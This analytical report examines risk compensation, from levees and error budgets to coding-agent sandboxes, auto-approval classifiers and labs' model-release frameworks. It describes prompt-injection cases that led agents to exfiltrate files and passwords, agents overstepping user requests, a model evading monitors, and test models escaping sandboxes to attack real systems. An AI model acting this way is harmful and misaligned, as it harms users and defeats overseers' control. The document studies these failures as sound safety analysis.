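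The third experiment suggests that control also distracts people from other dangers. It again compared certain and random publication, with 200 students. Some were told that teaching staff, as well as students, would be able to see the website. The larger audience made students noticeably less willing to answer intrusive questions when publication was random, but made much less difference when it was certain.

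Brandimarte and colleagues compare their results to the Peltzman effect. Because they assigned students at random, their experiments are much better evidence of cause than a change in poisoning rates. But the experiments measured disclosure, not harm, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no objective standard for judging whether the students revealed too much. A student may also see less danger in a campus survey than a company sees in its customer records.

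### Error budgets

Some companies have a policy of using added safety to change their software faster. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, recommends that a team set a target for the share of time its service should be available and track unplanned downtime against it. The downtime the target allows is called the error budget.

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% uptime target allows about 43 minutes of downtime. Suppose each bad release, meaning a new version of the software that breaks the service, causes 20 minutes of downtime before the team restores the old version. The team can then have two bad releases a month and still meet the target. If better rollback cuts each outage to 4 minutes, the team can have ten.

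| | Slow rollback | Fast rollback, same number of releases | Fast rollback, budget spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of downtime per bad release | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad releases a month | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Total downtime in minutes | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Harm that each bad release does at once and rollback can't undo | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The team can use the extra room to increase its exposure or to take less care. If it makes 40 releases a month and 5% of them are bad, it can go to 200 releases a month with the same share bad, or keep to 40 but test them so much less that a quarter are bad.

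O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which describes the same approach, states that developers and the engineers who keep the service running "aim to spend the error budget getting maximum feature velocity". In other words, they try to release new features as fast as the budget allows. Precautions such as releasing a change to a small share of users first help partly by leaving more of the budget for faster launches.

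If a team does use its whole budget, the offset for downtime is 100%. Of these cases, this is the closest to Wilde's risk homeostasis, except that the target is a number managers have written down and can therefore change. If they tighten the target to 99.98% when they install the faster rollback, the budget falls to about 8.6 minutes, again enough for two bad releases. Users then keep nearly all of the added reliability.

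Spending the downtime budget can be reasonable, since users may barely notice 40 minutes of downtime a month and they get new features sooner. But the budget doesn't count some kinds of harm. Suppose one bad release in a hundred sends customers' details to the wrong people as soon as it goes live. Two bad releases a month would cause such a leak about once every four years, while ten would cause one about every ten months, even if total downtime stayed the same.

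The amount of uncounted harm depends on whether it happens at once or builds up over time. If a faulty release sends wrong bills at a steady rate until somebody withdraws it, ten faulty releases that are each live for 4 minutes send as many wrong bills as two that are each live for 20 minutes, but any harm that occurs immediately on release happens five times as often.

The error budget shows that a well-run company can deliberately choose full compensation, but it doesn't show how often companies do. A team may leave some of its budget unused because it has no more useful features to release, or because it wants a reserve for accidents unrelated to releases.

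### Who takes the risk and when they find out

The cases differ in who chooses the extra risk, who suffers from it and how long the choice can look like a good one.

| Case | Who takes the extra risk | Who is harmed | When they find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levees | Officials, builders and house buyers | Residents, and taxpayers who fund the recovery | Often after decades |
| Medicine caps | Parents | Their children | Usually within hours of a poisoning, but most families never have one |
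| O-rings | Managers | Astronauts | Within about a minute of the launch, too late to act |
| Privacy controls | The person who discloses | Mostly the same person | Perhaps years later, or never |
| Error budgets | The team that releases the software | Its users | Within minutes for downtime, perhaps never for a leak |

Parents care a great deal about their children and students about their own reputations, yet both groups may have relaxed when given a protective device. Caring about the victim doesn't help much if people believe the device has dealt with the danger. This evidence doesn't neatly fit the natural expectation that people compensate most when somebody else bears the harm.

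Fast feedback can correct that belief, but only for the kinds of failure that people see. A software team notices downtime at once but may not notice a leak for years. Homeowners behind a levee are in a similar position, because each small flood it stops gives them a reason to trust it without showing them what will happen when the river comes over the top.

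## How users of coding agents respond to sandboxes, checkpoints and automatic approval

Hedlund's conditions suggest that programmers who use coding agents will often compensate for risk. The best-documented agent is Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic sells. Anthropic added three safeguards to it between September 2025 and March 2026 and has published detailed figures on how people use it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a company that benefits when people use the agent more.

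### Checkpoints

In September 2025, Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code. The program saves the state of the code before each change, and a user can return to an earlier version by pressing the escape key twice. Anthropic advertised larger tasks as a benefit of this safeguard, telling users that it would let them "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks".

Checkpoints restore only files that Claude changed with its own editing tools. According to Anthropic's current documentation, they don't restore files that the agent changed by running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). They also miss most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts, although Anthropic recommended checkpoints especially in combination with subagents. Users can recover much of what checkpoints miss with Git, a separate system that records versions of a project,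 and Anthropic advises them to keep using it.

Suppose a programmer used to set tasks that involved ten file edits and one shell command, and now sets tasks with a hundred edits and ten commands. Checkpoints can undo the edits, but each task now includes ten times as many commands that the programmer can't reverse.

The announcement gives no figures on whether people set larger tasks. Any increase that autumn would be hard to attribute to the checkpoints, because Anthropic released a new default model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same set of upgrades and promoted subagents and background tasks at the same time.

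### Sandboxes

A month later, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a sandbox for shell commands that limits which folders the agent can change and which internet addresses it can reach. Both limits are needed because an agent with free network access could send out a user's secret keys, and an agent with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

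Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command, but inside the sandbox it mostly doesn't. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

The software removed the prompts, so the drop doesn't by itself show that users became less careful. But a user who turns on the sandbox to get rid of prompts is knowingly replacing supervision with a barrier. Anthropic recommends doing so: "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight."

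This is sensible if the agent can't reach anything valuable. The danger is in whatever the sandbox has to leave open. In one case, hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to upload a user's other files to an attacker's account. The upload went through Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox had to allow for the product to work. Anthropic has since closed this gap, but a user who had stopped watching because of the sandbox would not have noticed the upload.

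*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, three of whom said they paid less attention in a controlled environment. In a follow-up survey, 82% of 107 respondents said they were more likely to grant an agent permission when it worked in an isolated environment, and 55% when safeguards constrained risky actions. This is fairly direct evidence of risk compensation, but it doesn't show how many more permissions users grant, and granting more inside a sandbox may reduce safety only slightly.

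Anthropic describes a similar change in its own behaviour. It would once have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but a year later such access was routine. It says that its developers are more productive as a result, that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, and that the damage a failure could do has grown. The break-even calculation depends on all three quantities, but Anthropic gives no numbers for them.

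### Approval fatigue

The oldest safeguard in Claude Code is the user's ability to reject a command before it runs. This check had weakened well before automatic approval arrived, as people tired of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

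A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual prompts, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed.

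*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, automatic approval by the user contributed to the problem, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. We can't estimate the risk of automatic approval from these counts, because we don't know how many people used it without trouble.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. For most kinds of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported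 approving without close review more often than other developers did.

Letting people write permission rules in advance may not help much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, people who wrote their own rules blocked fewer unauthorised actions than those who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. The rule-writers had set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved the actions when prompted.

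Most of this behavior is closer to automation complacency than to risk compensation. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which can happen without any new safeguard. But this decline affects how much of a new safeguard's benefit is offset, because people who were hardly checking before lose less protection if the safeguard leads them to stop.

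### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how users' behavior changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people are moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, and aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

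This is a good reason not to treat automatic approval as a complete loss of supervision. But interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions when they take effect at once. A user can stop an agent halfway through a bad rewrite, but once it has sent an email, interrupting it is too late.

Users also interrupted Claude mostly for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. Some corrections will have prevented harm, but the common reasons don't list stopping a dangerous action as a separate item. Anthropic later warned that supervising agents by interrupting them depends on users being skilled and attentive enough to notice a problem, and that it works much less well when several agents run at once.

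The figures also compare different people, and users who reach 750 sessions may have been more inclined to use automatic approval from the start. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the rise reflects people changing the setting to suit their preferences.

The pattern is weak evidence about the effects of checkpoints or sandboxes. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and had checkpoints almost from the beginning, so there is no comparison group without them. Anthropic describes the rise as gradual, which fits growing trust better than a sudden response to a new safeguard.

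### Automatic approval

In March 2026, Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second AI model, the classifier, approves actions instead of the user. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. When an action is blocked, Claude tries a safer approach or asks the user. The classifier is partly a generic safeguard, because it judges actions by their likely effects and so can stop some failures that nobody foresaw.

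In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended this to every plan. When users accept the default, Anthropic rather than the users has decided to give the agent more autonomy. These users show risk compensation only if they then give the agent riskier tasks or stop watching it.

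Some users clearly take on new kinds of work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who runs three or four sessions at once. He started one agent at 10 p.m. and found it had worked until 5 a.m., and he says only auto mode makes this possible. Such work creates new exposure to risk, just as building a suburb behind a new levee exposes more homes to flooding.

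The same customers also limit automatic approval in some cases. The Nuro engineer returns to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. All three seem to understand which actions they can't reverse. But Vorwerck writes for Anthropic, and customers in a promotional article are unlikely to be typical.

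### The test with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with human review, Anthropic hired a research vendor that paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The totals Anthropic gives allow us to fill in the rest:

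| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

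The strongest argument against a large offset is that people lose little protection when they stop reading prompts if they were stopping few dangerous commands anyway. The number of dangerous commands that got through fell from 910 to 116, so agents could attempt 7.8 times as many before 910 got through again. For people who previously bypassed every check, agents could attempt about nine times as many.

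The testers may have been less careful than real users, though, because a wrecked database in a test environment would have done them no harm. The 14% is also an average, which could result from ten careful people each stopping 95% of dangerous commands and ninety others each stopping 5%. The next table shows how switching to the classifier would affect users with different habits, assuming all dangerous commands were equally harmful.

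| Share of dangerous commands the user used to stop | Got through before, per 100 | Get through with the classifier, per 100 | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (checks bypassed) | 100 | 11 | 9.1 |
| 13.6% (average tester) | 86 | 11 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 89% | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 95% | 5 | 11 | 0.5 |

A factor below 1 means that harm rises even if use stays the same. The most careful users in the table would let through more than twice as many dangerous commands as before. Anthropic acknowledged this when it launched auto mode, writing that the feature is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

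Wu and colleagues' finding about developers of safety-critical systems suggests that the people with the most dangerous systems are not the most careful reviewers. Careful reviewers could keep auto mode off, but if these developers approve actions with less scrutiny than others, many of them would gain from a classifier.

### Why 2.6 is not a break-even factor

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant anything at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

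Dividing 6.3 by 2.4 gives 2.6, which looks like a break-even factor. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base). If we took both figures at face value and treated pull requests as a measure of use, harm would fall from 6.3 to 3.0 (1.25 × 2.4) instead of 2.4, so the extra use would offset only 15% of the reduction.

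But neither step is justified, because the 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.63 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. If they flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, serious harm would have been more than 2.6 times as common in manual sessions as in auto mode sessions.

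Users also chose which mode to use. If many people, like the Gusto engineer, switch to manual approval for live infrastructure, manual sessions will contain more chances to do serious damage, however carefully people review them. This would make auto mode look safer than it is. But auto mode sessions may also run longer and get more done, so a per-session comparison could understate auto mode's benefit.

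The 25% figure has similar problems. Teams that adopted auto mode early may already have been more productive, and pull request counts don't measure how much access people gave the agent or how closely they watched it.

Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An agent that stops every 45 minutes instead of every five may be doing the same work, so this increase does not show that the benefit found in the tester study, a factor of 7.8, has gone. The longer stretches do let a mistake cause more damage before anyone sees it, so they matter most for hazards the classifier misses.

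### Ambiguous requests and hidden instructions

The classifier's miss rate depends on the test. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study and 7% of a set of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic had strengthened the classifier in response to some of those attacks before the 7% was measured.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested an earlier version and found a far worse result. It used 128 requests written to make the user's goal clear but leave some doubt about which items the agent should act on or how risky the action was. Auto mode missed 81% of the resulting unauthorised actions. Over a third of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier did not check. Even among the actions it checked, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones. Machine Heart's *Can Claude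 Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* adds that auto mode did worst when the agent overstepped on a single item, and somewhat better when it acted on many at once.

Ji and colleagues chose these requests to be difficult, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since the test in April. The study didn't test human reviewers, who might have done just as badly. But the result shows that a large break-even factor can fall close to 1 when the classifier misses more. For a user who previously ran the agent with no checks, a miss rate of 81% gives a factor of only 1.2 (100/81), so a 25% increase in this kind of work would cancel the whole benefit.

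In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a short response to Anthropic's article of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He worries most about instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or software package for the agent to read, and he wants more independent confirmation that auto mode stops these. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

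An Anthropic exercise supports this preference. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a check on whether the action matched the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have helped. A user who drops the sandbox because auto mode feels safe enough would lose that protection.

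### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has developed similarly. By default it works inside a sandbox and asks the user before going beyond it. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a second agent answers these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than before.

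In an illustration drawn from use of Codex inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected seven. After those rejections, Codex found another way to proceed four times and asked the user three times. The reviewer caught 90% of artificial examples in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

As at Anthropic, many users had already found ways to avoid approval prompts. Some switched to "Full Access", which removes the sandbox, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command that began with "python". Auto-review makes these users safer if they return to the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't widen what the agent can reach by itself. OpenAI also requires its staff to use the sandbox, so they can't respond to the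 reviewer by removing it, but they can still compensate by starting more and longer tasks. Most work in the desktop version of Codex at OpenAI already uses Auto-review, measured by the amount of text the model processes.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, now uses a similar reviewer by default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of chats are interrupted. All three companies have moved from human to automatic approval, and their figures show that people face far fewer interruptions. However, the data from Codex and Cursor don't show whether harm in real use rose or fell.

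### Whether people delegate more when they can undo mistakes

Surveys suggest that people care about reversibility. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and one interviewee relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 Americans about everyday tasks as well as work. In written answers, respondents tended to want an agent that could do much of a task while a person kept oversight or the final decision.

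It is unclear whether safeguards lead developers to give coding agents more autonomy. If they did, developers who use more safeguards should tend to grant more autonomy. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in different activities with the use of different safeguards and found no statistically significant link in any of the 110 pairs. This counts against a strong effect but doesn't rule one out, because cautious people may both use more safeguards and grant less autonomy, which would hide any tendency of the safeguards to increase it.

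Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 students use an agent for five tasks. The students trusted the agent least when it emailed a professor (an average of 3.1 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). But the professor would see the email, and the students may have worried more about the professor's opinion than about being unable to undo it. They were less wary of having the agent check which assignment file to submit, even though the researchers had classed that task as both irreversible and higher-stakes.

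In another experiment, people didn't seem to distinguish reversible from irreversible tasks when deciding whether to use an AI assistant. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 tasks on an experimental website, such as reading, editing and deleting posts, and provided most of them with an assistant. They found no significant link between the type of task and whether students used the assistant, even for deletion. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in use. However, because the website was experimental, the students had little to lose if the assistant deleted the wrong post.

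These studies support the idea that people consider reversibility when they decide what to delegate. They don't show that adding rollback makes people delegate more, because none of them gave rollback to some people and withheld it from others for the same task.

### Better models and growing experience

Delegation was increasing before any of these safeguards arrived. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where people delegated a task to Claude rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. A rise in autonomy after September 2025 could therefore be the same trend continuing.

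Better models are clearly part of the explanation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People would reasonably intervene less often with an agent that fails less, whether or not they could undo its work.

Anthropic's data on the longest turns suggest that better models don't fully explain why these turns grew longer. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose smoothly from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, without the jumps we might expect when new models came out. Anthropic suggests growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as possible reasons, and those improvements could include checkpoints and sandboxes. But the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so any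 effect was limited to a small share of use. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as many new users joined.

People can get better at supervising with experience, but they learn little about failures they don't notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about ways an agent can fail them, and the failures the users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

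Improvements in models can also hide an offset. Suppose an agent causes 100 units of harm a year. A better model halves the harm per task, a new safeguard halves it again, and people triple their use, so total harm falls to 75 (100 × ½ × ½ × 3). The safeguard's effect depends on how much use would have grown with the better model alone. If use would have grown to 1.5 times its original level, harm would have been 75 without the safeguard too (100 × ½ × 1.5), so extra use offset all of the safeguard's benefit. If use would have tripled anyway, harm without the safeguard would have been 150 (100 × ½ × 3), and the offset was zero.

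The published totals are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what similar people would have done without the safeguard. Auto mode became the default on different plans at different times, which might allow a comparison like those between states with and without seat-belt laws. So far, though, Anthropic's figures on real use compare people who chose their own mode.

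## How safeguards affect developers' decisions to release and test models

Users of coding agents rarely record what they would have done without a safeguard. The companies that build the most capable models come closer, because they publish rules for releasing dangerous models. These rules let a company release a model that has crossed a danger threshold if the company judges the safeguards good enough.

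### When the rules permit a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI rates a model High in one of these areas if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI won't deploy High models "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Critical models also need safeguards during development.

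Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has passed a threshold stays private until an internal review body "determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. For the most serious thresholds, the reviewers also need a safety case.

Under a similar rule in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold once it had put specified stronger safeguards in place. Under the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company instead publishes regular reports explaining whether its models' risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". It made the change because it feared that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a very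 capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead over its competitors.

All three companies judge their own safeguards, and their standards are loose. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman objects that for misuse of High-capability models "it's very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

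None of these standards puts a number on how much "acceptable" risk may remain, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is compensating for risk. If a company always released models up to a fixed amount of risk, each better safeguard would let it release a more dangerous model. But a company could also treat the standard as a ceiling and stay well below it.

The rules partly account for exposure. Google DeepMind's reviewers can consider the scope of a deployment, since a small private release may pose much less risk than a large public one. OpenAI reviews a model again if a significant change, such as a major new feature, means that the old report on its safeguards no longer applies. This should catch large changes the company makes, but it may miss a gradual shift by users toward giving the same product riskier tasks.

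### What the company would have released otherwise

A company that builds safeguards so that it can release a model is acting deliberately, and its rules allow this. Whether the release offsets any of the safeguards' protection depends on what the company would have done without them.

Suppose a public release would cause 100 units of harm a year without safeguards and 20 with them. The company installs the safeguards and releases the model to everyone. The table shows the offset for three things the company might have done without the safeguards.

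| Release without the safeguards | Harm without the safeguards | Harm with the safeguards, same release | Harm after the public release | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| To fewer people, with 30% as much use | 30 | 6 | 20 | 58% |
| To a few testers, with 5% as much use | 5 | 1 | 20 | 475% |

Publicly releasing the same model with the same safeguards can involve no risk compensation or a severe backfire, depending on what the company would have done without the safeguards. If it would have released the model to everyone anyway, the safeguards prevented 80 units of harm, but if it would have limited the model to a few testers, the safeguards led to 15 extra units. The release might still be worthwhile in the second case if millions of people find the model useful, but the safeguards wouldn't have made the world safer.

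A company's rules suggest which row applies but don't prove it. A company that promises never to release a dangerous model without safeguards might break the promise under pressure. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must say publicly that it is relaxing them, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk.

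### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the hacking abilities of its model Astra, so it had to apply the rules in its framework for Critical models. These require OpenAI to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards. OpenAI announced stricter controls the same day and paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Such a halt can evidently be brief or partial if the company quickly decides what the standard should be.

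OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later, describing it in *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

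In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework two weeks before it confirmed Astra's rating. A company that writes a standard while preparing a release has an incentive to choose one its model can meet, though nothing in OpenAI's announcements shows that it did so.

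OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added software that blocks dangerous answers, and restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to approved security organisations. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, compared with 92% under the settings for approved defenders, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model.

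Astra is also harder to talk into helping with forbidden cyber tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When attackers tried this in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol refused 59%, so the share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If people made the same number of these requests, each answer from Astra would have to do 4.8 times as much harm (41/8.5) for the total to match Sol's.

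Astra's answers may well be more harmful, because it is much better at hacking. The security company Irregular gave both models 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, and Astra solved 86 while Sol solved 34. A count of solved challenges doesn't measure harm, so we can't weigh it directly against the 4.8. The refusal figures may also make Astra look better than it is. OpenAI notes that the attacks in a similar set of tests were designed to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly.

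The evidence on Astra's own misbehaviour is mixed too. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flagged acts were equally harmful, people could give Astra about twice as many tasks as Sol before it caused as much harm. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which monitors check for warning signs, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to.

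OpenAI does not say in these documents what it would have released without the new safeguards. Its rules forbade an unprotected public release, and it delayed Astra while it strengthened the protections. Without them, it might have offered Astra to a few security companies, waited longer, or trained a weaker model. People would have kept using Sol in the meantime, so the right baseline is the harm from Sol, which isn't zero. Releasing Astra may have reduced harm if people mostly gave it tasks they used to give Sol, but it may have increased harm if it attracted many new tasks or let attackers do things they couldn't do with Sol.

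OpenAI states that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a standard that concerns only how much risk remains. A release could meet it and still be riskier than what the company would have done without the safeguards.

On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. These agents give the model more autonomy, but OpenAI might have launched them regardless of how good its safeguards were, because customers want agents that need less attention.

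### Mythos and the first chatbots

Anthropic took a more gradual route with its Mythos models, offering them only under restricted access in April 2026. Restricted access is itself a safeguard, and its effect depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. If Anthropic would have released the models to everyone, the restriction prevented harm with no offsetting increase in risk. If it would have kept them inside the company, being able to choose its customers led it to take on some extra risk. The same comparison applies each time Anthropic expands access.

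Anthropic's written policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important institutions, and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Decisions about a model that is dangerous mainly as a hacker therefore depend on a general judgement of risks and benefits by Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy.

Anthropic, however, has openly linked its safeguards to avoiding a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's position that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, which suggests that it might have had to otherwise. This is closer to a description of what would have happened without the safeguards than anything in OpenAI's account of Astra, but it doesn't specify how long the pause would have lasted or which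 models it would have covered.

Training from human feedback may be a much earlier example. People rate a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind people rate highly. This makes the model better at following instructions and more likely to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way before releasing it in 2022. Without this training, companies might have been too worried about offensive or dangerous answers to offer chatbots to the public.

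This is only a conjecture, because the same training also made chatbots far more useful. Companies may have released them widely because people wanted them, with safety making little difference. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how widely a company would have released a chatbot that was just as useful but less safe. Human feedback also isn't a fully generic safeguard, since raters can only penalize failures they notice.

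### Tests that reached real systems

Companies also take risks when they test what a model can do before release. In 2026, models in several cybersecurity tests got out of their test environments and attacked real systems.

In OpenAI's case, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking ExploitGym, a test in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra was not involved. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which implies that the test ran without them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's monitoring had focused on its employees' use of the best models and on its most advanced training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools.

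Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation and assumed the models were isolated, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

In a separate incident in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute reports that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic, the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off.

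Testers may have taken these risks because they trusted the barriers around the models, which would be risk compensation. But they may have needed to switch off some protections anyway, because a model that refuses to attack anything will score badly on a hacking test even if it can hack very well. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons.

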